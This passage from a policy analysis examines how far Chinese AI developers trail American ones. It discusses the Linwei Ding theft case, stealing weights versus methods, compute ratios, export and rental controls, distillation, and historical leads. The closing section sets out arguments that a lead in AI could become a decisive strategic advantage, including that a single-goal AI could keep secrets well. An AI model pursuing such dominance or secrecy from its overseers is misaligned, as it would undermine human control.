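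Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August and upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. According to the judge, the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding hoped "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). By then he had already copied the files. The Justice Department's January statement that Ding stole on behalf of China's government is still online but out of date.

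Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen" theft. In his August ruling, however, he had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360 reports in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

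A second set of claims comes from the State Department, which imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies on 19 October. The four are MiraclePlus, a start-up investor founded by a former Microsoft executive, and three companies linked to it. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports the accusations and Beijing's reply that China's progress has nothing to do with stolen secrets. The table separates what the court decided from what officials allege.

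| Claim | Made by | Position after the October sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Ding stole Google's trade secrets | Prosecutors | Jury convicted, judge upheld, Ding is appealing |
| Ding meant or knew that the theft would help the Chinese government | Prosecutors | Jury convicted, judge acquitted, Justice Department is appealing |
| Zhisuan took part in or benefited from the theft | State Department | Grounds for sanctions, not part of the verdict |
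| MiraclePlus funded Zhisuan | State Department | MiraclePlus denies it |

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports Ding's appeal, and The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports MiraclePlus's denial.

The theft may not have helped anyone build a better model. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but a conviction for stealing trade secrets does not require proof that the thief used them. Zhisuan was a small start-up, and designs for Google's custom chips are of limited use to a company that cannot have such chips made. The software for coordinating thousands of chips could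 be more useful, because some of the ideas would carry over to other hardware, but DeepSeek solved similar problems on Nvidia's chips and published its solutions.

### Stealing a model and stealing a method

A model's weights are a finished product stored in one set of files. At eight bits per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive and would take about 15 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A thief with enough chips and suitable software could use the model almost at once, without paying for the years of research behind it.

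But a stolen model does not improve after the theft. Suppose a follower's own models are always seven months behind the leader's, and it steals the leader's newest model on the day it comes out. The follower's lag falls to zero that day, then grows by one day each day as the leader's models improve. After seven months, the follower's own models reach the level of the stolen one, and the lag is seven months again.

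A stolen method takes longer to help the follower, who must train a new model with it, but it can improve every later model too. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a method that halves the compute is equivalent to about three and a half months of progress. The benefit lasts until the follower would have found the method itself or read about it in a paper.

This comparison understates the value of stolen weights if the thief does more than run the model. With the weights, a laboratory could train its own models on the reasoning traces and token probabilities that American companies hide, and no company could cut off its access. The stolen model could also write code and run experiments for the laboratory's next model. A theft of weights would therefore help with distillation, and its effects could last longer than seven months.

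A company can help protect model weights by keeping them on a few machines and watching for very large transfers. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND described 38 ways of stealing weights and set out five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Methods are harder to contain because engineers need to read about them to do their jobs, and the important part may fit on one page or in someone's memory. Google detected Ding's copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But he had uploaded files for about a year, and in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

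The public cases against Chinese companies do not establish that any of them obtained the weights of an American frontier model. The Ding case concerned documents about infrastructure, and the distillation complaints of 2026 mainly concern answers collected through customer accounts. The measured lag is evidence against a large theft, since a company that held the best American model could have released something equally good within weeks, and Chinese developers have usually needed months. This evidence is weak, however, because a thief would have good reasons to keep the model for internal use.

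Court cases cover only the thefts that someone noticed and could prove. Copying leaves the original in place, so a company may never know about a theft. Ding was an unusually conspicuous thief. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree", advertising Google's technology to investors in China.

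## Estimates of the gap without American help

Chinese developers learn from American ones through published papers, models' answers, new employees and possibly theft. Nobody can rerun the past few years with those channels closed, so any figure for the gap without them has to be modelled. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the American advantage in compute should put China about 13 months behind, and that distillation makes up roughly half of that. ChinaTalk considers this the best estimate so far.

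### The difference in compute

IFP estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even including what Chinese companies rent abroad. Two earlier estimates, both from 2025, were lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put the ratio at roughly ten, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a factor of five. Those two compare whole countries, whereas ChinaTalk presents IFP's figure as a comparison between developers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* instead applies the figure of 16 to the two countries.

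ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China has bought legally, smuggled in or made, and those it can use remotely. The total is equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022. This comparison counts only arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and software, and Chinese suppliers are behind in both.

China's shortage of AI chips starts with manufacturing. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, as 80,000 Hours explains. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned sales of the fast memory these chips need. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies the same two bottlenecks. The Chinese company CXMT has started making a generation of this memory that South Korean companies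 first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

The resulting gap in chip output is far larger than the gap in the compute developers can use. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an IFP estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips that year. The American figure was 6.89 million, or 43 to 111 times as many. American developers have only 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers because so much of China's compute comes from American chips.

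A lack of money also limits Chinese companies. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese startups lack capital as well as access to chips. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent around a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. That lower spending could reflect limited access to chips as well as a lack of money, since a company that cannot buy the best chips also spends less on chips.

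### How American chips reach Chinese developers

Chinese companies can get access to American chips by buying permitted types, smuggling banned ones or renting time on machines abroad. According to the Hindustan Times, IFP estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's compute supply and smuggled chips another fifth.

The rules on legal sales to China have changed repeatedly. In January 2026 the United States opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, which is better than the chips previously allowed but not Nvidia's best. That month, members of Congress were also pushing to restrict remote access to advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says this combination sent mixed signals about what Washington wanted. To protect its own chip industry, Beijing then told Chinese companies to hold off buying the H200.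 The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards to use for AI. Nvidia makes these cards for gaming and design, and they fall just under the export limits.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates their number by simulation, using evidence about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and about their resale in China. In one case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours.

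Until late 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them in. Tencent had a deal to use Oracle's chips, and ByteDance ran a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented machines were in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them, then carry it home.

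The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have allowed this renting on purpose, because it let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services and left the government something it could restrict later.

### The rental rule of November 2026

Washington began to use that leverage on 19 November 2026, when a new Commerce Department rule took effect. The rule covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced compute to companies headquartered in China, as Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Some operators already doing this need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the department will judge requests case by case. The department has fewer powers over data centres inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May that selling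 chips to a company operating in America does not count as an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

The first reported effects are delays. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia have spare capacity, which suggests they have already lost Chinese customers.

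The rule probably doesn't fully explain the delay to GLM-5.5, which Reuters reported on 26 November, only a week after the rule took effect. Data-centre owners may have cut off Chinese customers early, but Z.ai was also dealing with new defences against distillation. Chan told Lin's outlet that those defences would affect updates to existing models first, because such updates rely on post-training. The loss of rented compute, Chan said, would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships.

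The damage will also be uneven. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and have other businesses to pay for AI. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and need new models to attract investors. The Hindustan Times mentions possible ways round the rule, such as middlemen renting machines in Japan or Kazakhstan, or H200s reaching China in small numbers from stocks in Hong Kong.

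In the longer run, China could replace many of the American chips. UBS, a bank, thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. But the total supply could still be small, so this forecast does not show that China will have enough compute.

### Turning compute into months

A compute ratio can be converted into a lead in time if the frontier's *effective compute* grows at a steady rate. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If companies triple their compute in a year, and better methods make each operation five times as useful, effective compute grows 15-fold.

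Call that yearly factor g, and suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute but both use equally good methods. The follower is then where the leader was t years ago, with g^t = R. In months,

lead = 12 × ln R / ln g.

The table gives the lead for several compute ratios and growth rates.

| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Lead at 5× growth a year | Lead at 15× | Lead at 30× |
|---|---|---|---|
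| 5× | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10× | 17 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 16× | 21 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 50× | 29 months | 17 months | 14 months |

IFP worked from the historical relationship between compute and capability. Its result, 13 months for a ratio of 16, corresponds to growth of about 13 times a year in this formula. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which implies slower growth of about 3 to 10 times a year.

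IFP then estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, based on the little evidence available, including DeepSeek's experiments with training smaller models on R1's answers. According to 80,000 Hours, this is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison follows from the formula, in which leads add when ratios multiply. Since 4 × 4 = 16, a factor of four produces half the lead that a factor of 16 does.

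Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5 months, close to the measured lag. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because experiments with DeepSeek's small student models are a poor guide to what a company gains by distilling Claude into a model with trillions of parameters.

The Hindustan Times cites a similar estimate by Saif Khan, whom it places at the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington. Khan thinks the gap, now three to six months, could almost double without distillation. The Institute for Progress, whose figures imply the same doubling, also lists him as a fellow. The article does not connect the two estimates, but they may well come from the same work, so Khan's shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

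ChinaTalk adds two months to the measured lag to account for models that American companies use internally before release. It also estimates that American progress helps China by somewhat more than 6.5 months, because Chinese companies can wait a few months and buy training datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning far more cheaply than American companies did when these were new. With both adjustments, China would be more than 15 months behind without American help. ChinaTalk's summary gives 13 to 14 months, which appears to leave the adjustments out.

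"Without help" can also mean without American chips, a much stricter condition. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, count smuggled compute as American help, along with distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers. IFP's ratio of 16 still includes the American chips that China uses. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. At IFP's implied growth rate, that ratio would mean a lead of about 18 months. 80,000 Hours also expects American chips to provide two-thirds of Chinese compute by the end of 2027. Removing them would triple IFP's ratio to 48, which implies almost the same lead.

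The formula suggests a smaller effect for the November rule. If Chinese developers lost the quarter of their compute that they rent, the lead would grow by about 1.3 months. If they also lost the fifth that is smuggled, it would grow by nearly three months in total. A company that rented three-quarters of its compute would fall another six and a half months behind if it lost that access, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on a firm like Moonshot. These figures also assume that IFP's shares for China as a whole apply to its AI developers.

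### How far to trust the conversion

The estimated lead depends more on the growth rate of effective compute than on the compute ratio. At IFP's implied growth rate, halving the ratio from 16 to 8 shortens the lead by only about three months. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, compute alone implies a lead of 21 months, but China is 14 months closer than that, and other factors have to explain the difference. At thirtyfold growth, the difference is only about three months.

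Estimates of catch-up progress leave the growth rate uncertain. If catch-up progress is 10- to 20-fold a year and compute also triples each year, the formula gives a lead of eight to ten months. But those estimates already include the benefit of distillation, so subtracting another 6.5 months would count that benefit twice.

A national total can also mislead, because no company trains a model on all of a country's chips. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If the United States had five times China's compute, China had at most a sixth of the world's total, about as much as Google alone. The project concluded that China could catch up, or even lead, if it concentrated its compute better than the United States did. That would require competing companies to hand over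 compute, their scarcest resource, although a government could order them to.

Companies also use chips to serve customers, and American companies have more customers. Suppose an American developer has 16 times a Chinese rival's compute but uses half of it for research and training, while the rival uses three-quarters. The American developer then has just under 11 times as much compute for building models, and its lead falls from 13 months to 11. The remaining chips are still valuable. RAND compares AI systems to remote employees and points out that a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many, even if both countries' models are equally good.

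Chinese developers may use their compute more efficiently. This would explain the whole 6.5 months without distillation only if they got four times as much out of each chip as American developers do. A twofold advantage would explain half. Moonshot has told Chinese media that the gains in Kimi K3 came from changes in architecture, not distillation. War on the Rocks attributes R1's breakthrough mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and describes Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents as homegrown too. It predicts that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

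A lasting fourfold advantage seems unlikely, because American companies can read the same papers and have more compute for experiments. Astral Codex Ten found no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 that China uses compute more efficiently. But some advantage is plausible, and IFP's estimate would then overstate how much distillation helped. Interconnects also argues that the reported uses of Claude probably did not all help equally, since much distillation is routine work that many other models can do, such as cleaning existing data.

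ByteDance is a rare example of a large Chinese developer that says it has stopped using distillation. The Hindustan Times reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff the company would not use distillation to improve its models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. In the remarks the paper cites, he did not say by how many months. Still, he had little reason to exaggerate the harm from his own decision, and ByteDance has far more money than most of its Chinese rivals.

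The American defences of autumn 2026 would not necessarily remove the whole benefit either. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But a programming agent has to send its edits and commands to the customer's computer, where the customer can record them. ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese developer can train on those actions, check the resulting code with tests and then add its own reinforcement learning without seeing the reasoning.

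### If American developers slow down

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) argues that AI development should leave enough time for safety work. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises his plan as outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies in democratic countries and, eventually, global coordination. Amodei does not propose to halt training, but he thinks the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down on their own. If they slow down more than that, he writes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

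If Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, his claim follows by subtraction. American companies with a 6.5-month lead could give up 6.5 months of progress before China drew level. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have fewer American advances to learn from. The Hindustan Times compares them to a water-skier, who may move faster than the boat for a while but cannot overtake it.

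IFP's figures allow a comparison of the two views. Suppose China would be 13 months behind without distillation, and distillation always halves the gap there would otherwise be. If American companies lose some months of progress while China's own research continues at full speed, the gap changes as follows.

| American progress lost | Gap if China's progress is independent | Gap if distillation closes half |
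|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 9 months | China leads by 2.5 months | 2 months |
| 13 months | China leads by 6.5 months | None |

In the second case, American companies could give up twice as much progress before losing the lead, because China would gain less from distillation as the gap shrank. Blocking distillation would raise the starting gap to 13 months, but China would still catch up once American companies had given up 13 months of progress. So a larger measured lead would not always give American companies more time for safety. Blocking might still help if it forced Chinese developers to use scarce compute on work that distillation had let them skip.

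Amodei's essay is weakest where it treats the lead as a fixed amount of time. He also advises keeping the lead as large as possible without saying how large it must be before it can be used, and Qian suspects that Washington will therefore never feel comfortable slowing down. In a separate set of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that tighter chip controls and less distillation could give democracies a "commanding lead", while looser controls would leave China close to the frontier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such policies, but Amodei could still be right about the danger. If a government relied on ChinaTalk's argument and the argument was wrong, it could lose the lead before it noticed.

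ChinaTalk's case depends on how much of China's progress comes from American help rather than its own work, which nobody has measured well. Help would also continue after American progress slowed, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on sale and from answers they have already collected. If they follow ByteDance in accepting weaker models while building up their own research, they will depend less on American help over time. The water-skier comparison fails here because a Chinese laboratory would carry on with its own chips and staff after losing American help.

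The effect of an American slowdown also depends on how it is done. ChinaTalk first considers limits on American companies' compute or on their use of AI to automate research. A single cut would shorten the lead less than it might seem. If American developers gave up half their compute, their advantage in compute would fall from 16 times China's to 8, and the lead without distillation would fall from 13 months to just under ten. A continuing limit is a greater threat to the lead. If American compute stopped growing while China's tripled each year, the sixteenfold advantage would disappear in about two and a half years.

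Such a limit could also weaken the export controls. 80,000 Hours argues that keeping chips from China costs sellers little now, because American customers want every chip they can get. If those customers had to buy fewer, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China.

### If American developers delay their releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, research continues at the same pace, but American companies hold each model back for an extra six months of safety tests. Chinese developers then have to learn from older models.

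Under the same assumptions, the gap between China's models and America's internal ones would grow from 6.5 months to 9.5. Without distillation, Chinese models would be 13 months behind those internal models and seven months behind the newest American model Chinese developers could query. Distillation would close half of that seven-month gap. The gap between publicly available models would therefore shrink from 6.5 months to 3.5, and China would seem to be catching up while falling further behind. Anyone who measured the lead by release dates might conclude that the delay had failed and call for ending it.

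Delays would also reduce what American companies earn from each new model, although ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese rivals. And a model that only employees can use could still be stolen, which would give a rival the capabilities that the delay was meant to withhold.

The delay would have to cover all the leading American companies. If one of them released its models on time, Chinese developers could distil those models and lose little, while the companies that waited would lose customers. The companies would therefore need the kind of agreement with each other that Amodei proposes as his second step.

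## How earlier technological leads lasted or ended

Estimates of the AI gap rely on a few years of data about one technology. Writers on first-mover advantage, a benefit of arriving first that later arrivals cannot easily obtain, draw on a much longer record, which is mixed. The Soviet Union copied both the American atomic bomb and American microchips. It had the bomb within about four years of the United States but never caught up in chips.

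### Bombs and space projects

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compares when rival countries first had strategically important technologies, including bombs and space projects. He finds that the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead, according to KatjaGrace's chapter summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). The table gives American and Soviet dates for four such technologies.

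| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 37 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 |

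The Soviet hydrogen bomb can be dated to 1953 or 1955. The device tested in 1953 got only a small part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test the more powerful two-stage design, which the Americans had used in 1952, until 1955. As with DeepSeek-R1, the lag depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union built both the atomic and hydrogen bombs after the United States, but it reached space first.

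China's average lag of seven months in AI is within Bostrom's range, but he judges how much such a lead matters by comparing it with the length of the "takeoff", the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, a project a few months ahead will probably finish before any rival starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed to KatjaGrace's post, replies that new technologies usually spread around the world, or at least throughout a wartime coalition. In his view, anyone who expects AI to give a small group lasting dominance has to explain why AI is unusual.

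### The Soviet bomb and Soviet microchips

The American atomic monopoly lasted from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* says that forecasts of when it would end crucially influenced American policy. The forecasts were often poor: in July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviet test, American intelligence thought the most probable date was mid-1953.

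Soviet scientists building an atomic bomb had several kinds of help that AI developers would recognise. Hiroshima had proved that a bomb would work. The American government published an outline of its methods in August 1945, and spies supplied much of what it left out. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which therefore saved perhaps two or three years.

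Spies couldn't supply the Soviet Union with uranium, which was scarce there at first, just as stealing a training method doesn't provide the chips to use it. But copying the American bomb didn't prevent Soviet scientists from improving on it, and in 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy.

In chips, by contrast, the Soviet Union copied American products but stayed behind. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes a Soviet official who gave engineers a smuggled chip from Texas and told them: "copy it. One-for-one, without any deviations." Miller argues that this policy condemned the Soviet Union to second place, as AI Under Heaven recounts. By the time Soviet factories could make a copy, American companies were selling something better. Engineers could also learn little from a finished chip about the pure materials, machines and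 settings needed to make millions like it.

Much of the contrast comes from what the two products are for. A bomb four years out of date can still destroy a city, so a country that wants to deter an attack doesn't need the newest design. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, a four-year-old chip has only a quarter as many as a new one. AI models are more like chips when companies compete for customers who want the best available, and more like bombs when a particular level of ability is enough, for example to break into a poorly defended network.

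AI Under Heaven suggests that Chinese AI may have the Soviet chip problem. It quotes DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that if China did not close the gap between originality and imitation, it "will forever be a follower". Chinese AI companies do face this danger, but they are better placed than Soviet chip factories were. They can train a good model once they understand the method and have enough compute, and they have developed methods that American companies can use. China's chipmakers are closer to the Soviet position because they cannot buy the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

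### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Many scholars of international relations assume that rising powers have an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that they can save time and money by using research that richer countries have already paid for. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that this advantage has largely disappeared.

Gilli and Gilli compare battleships with stealth fighters. In December 1906, Britain put into service HMS *Dreadnought*, the first of a new and much more powerful type of battleship. Germany had a comparable ship in service by October 1909, less than three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017. Even then, they argue, China was struggling to match American fighters.

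One reason is that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers acquire it through practice and cannot fully explain it in a document. Such knowledge "can hardly be stolen," according to the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, quoted in War on the Rocks.

Advanced weapons also leave so little room for error that an imitator can get almost everything right and still build an engine that is unsafe to fly. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis write that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance on each flight, an aircraft would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one engine failure in 1,000 flights.

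The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) agrees that the most advanced systems are hard to master, but argues that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are much easier. A rival can also weaken a lead without copying the leader's best weapon. According to CNAS (2020), an American defence think tank, stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and guided weapons helped the United States defeat Iraq in 1991 with a casualty ratio of 30 to 1. Other countries then invested in accurate missiles that threaten American bases and aircraft carriers, and in air defences against stealth aircraft.

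Much of what engineers at a frontier AI company know is tacit too, which fits the Gillis' account. But a finished model is much easier to copy than a fighter. Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model, while someone who steals an engine's plans still has to build the engine. Customers can also train another model on a model's answers, whereas watching an aircraft fly doesn't teach anyone how to make its turbine blades. And a model can be worth buying even if it fails at one task in a hundred. The Gillis believe that imitating advanced weapons no longer saves time or money, but imitating an AI model clearly still saves money. Their argument applies better to the machines that make AI chips than to AI models.

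### Pioneers in business

Companies have tried to exploit a head start in thousands of markets, so business offers more cases than military history. In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) reviewed the research and identified three ways a pioneer can benefit. It can keep a technological lead through experience or patents, buy scarce assets before its rivals, or win customers who would find it costly to switch. Lieberman (2026) adds network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. But pioneers pay more than followers to get started, and newer technology may make their product obsolete (UCLA Anderson Review, *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*).

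In AI, control of scarce assets looks like the strongest of these advantages, though American developers owe their advantage in compute to export controls as well as an early start. Switching costs look weak, because a programmer can often change suppliers with little work. A technological lead is also hard to protect because followers have many ways to learn from the leader.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tested how pioneers had fared. Earlier surveys found that pioneers held about 30 per cent of their markets, but those surveys covered only surviving companies and let them say whether they were pioneers. In one database, 52 per cent said they were. Golder and Tellis instead looked for the first company to sell each product by searching articles and books, many of them written when the product was new. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and analysed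 36 of the categories in detail.

They also identified the "early leader" in each category, the company with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

| Result in 36 categories | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis think they succeeded because they saw an opportunity and committed large resources to it. Ampex, for example, sold the first video recorders in 1963. Matsushita, whose nickname in Japan was a pun meaning "electronics that have been copied", entered in 1977 and became a leading manufacturer.

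Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as failed if it stopped selling the product under its original brand name, and 17 of the 36 pioneers (47 per cent) met that definition. One critic told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that this rate was too high, because many start-ups end when their owners sell them at a profit. The choice of products, however, probably lowered the rate. Golder and Tellis included seven categories because they had famous pioneers, and only two of those seven pioneers failed.

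Golder, Irwin and Mitra later studied how long market leaders, whether or not they were pioneers, stayed in front in 125 categories from 1921 to 2010. According to ARF's *Key Elements of Long-Term Market Leadership*, half of the leading brands lost first place within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and type of product, and hardly any regained it. Leading an established market can therefore be a lasting advantage, even though being first is a weak one.

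It is unclear which of these situations the American lead in AI resembles. OpenAI made chatbots popular with ChatGPT in late 2022, but four years later an Anthropic model topped the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic is also American, so the United States kept first place when OpenAI lost it. A country's lead can outlast that of any of its companies, so the failure rate of individual pioneers is weak evidence of how long the country's lead will last.

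### First invention and wide adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether inventing a technology first matters as much as people assume. He argues that when a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, emerges, economic power shifts towards the countries whose businesses adopt it most widely. Adoption takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

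Jeffrey Ding studies the three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries, and became the leading economic power. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and, for a time, in memory chips, but American businesses adopted computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States.

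If he is right, a seven-month lag in the best model matters little in a contest that takes decades. Chinese companies' open models could help China if they make adoption cheaper at home, although foreign businesses can download them too. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, instead expects the wealth that AI brings to depend directly on how intelligent the models are, AI Under Heaven reports, and he wants China to work on making the best models more intelligent. Which view is right depends on whether a slightly weaker model can do most of the same work. It often can today, but that could change if only the newest models can manage long projects without help.

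### The limits of historical comparison

None of these writers drew a random sample of technologies. Jeffrey Ding has three main cases and the Gillis have two, and the cases differ in many ways besides the one under discussion. The choice of races also matters. The table of bombs and space projects leaves out landing people on the Moon, which the United States did in 1969 and no other country has done. Including it would add a lag of more than 57 years. The Soviet Union gave up after the Americans won. Followers catch up only if they keep trying, and a few famous cases cannot show how often they stop.

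AI also differs from all these technologies because it may be able to do much of the research needed to improve itself. Bombs and battleships did not speed up the design of their successors. Microchips came closest, since engineers used computers to design new chips, but people still led the work.

AI could also speed up progress in other fields. OpenAI considers what would happen if, by 2030, AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. A navy seven months behind would then lack almost six years of progress at the old pace. It might still catch up after seven months, as followers often did in the past, but until then it would be much weaker than its rival.

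## Whether a lead in AI could become permanent

Some writers expect a lead in AI to outlast earlier technological leads because AI could speed up its own development. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. AI then improves much faster than it does now.
3. The leader gains more from this than its followers can copy.
4. The leader turns its advantage into power that no rival can later take away.

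If all of these conditions hold, a country that is only a few months ahead when AI takes over the research could stay ahead permanently. Chinese developers' record of catching up is evidence about copying, from years when people did most of the research. We cannot use it to predict how much AI will speed up research, or what a leader could do to its rivals with a few months' advantage.

### Bostrom's account and later versions

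Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages great enough to dominate the world. In *Superintelligence*, he accepts that copying normally helps followers catch up. But he compares a follower that falls too far behind to a cyclist who has lost the shelter of the riders in front, because it may not understand the leader's newest methods or may lack the equipment to use them.

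Bostrom also thinks an AI could keep secrets better than a company can. Companies leak partly because their employees have interests of their own. An AI system whose parts all share one goal would have no unhappy staff for rivals to hire or bribe.

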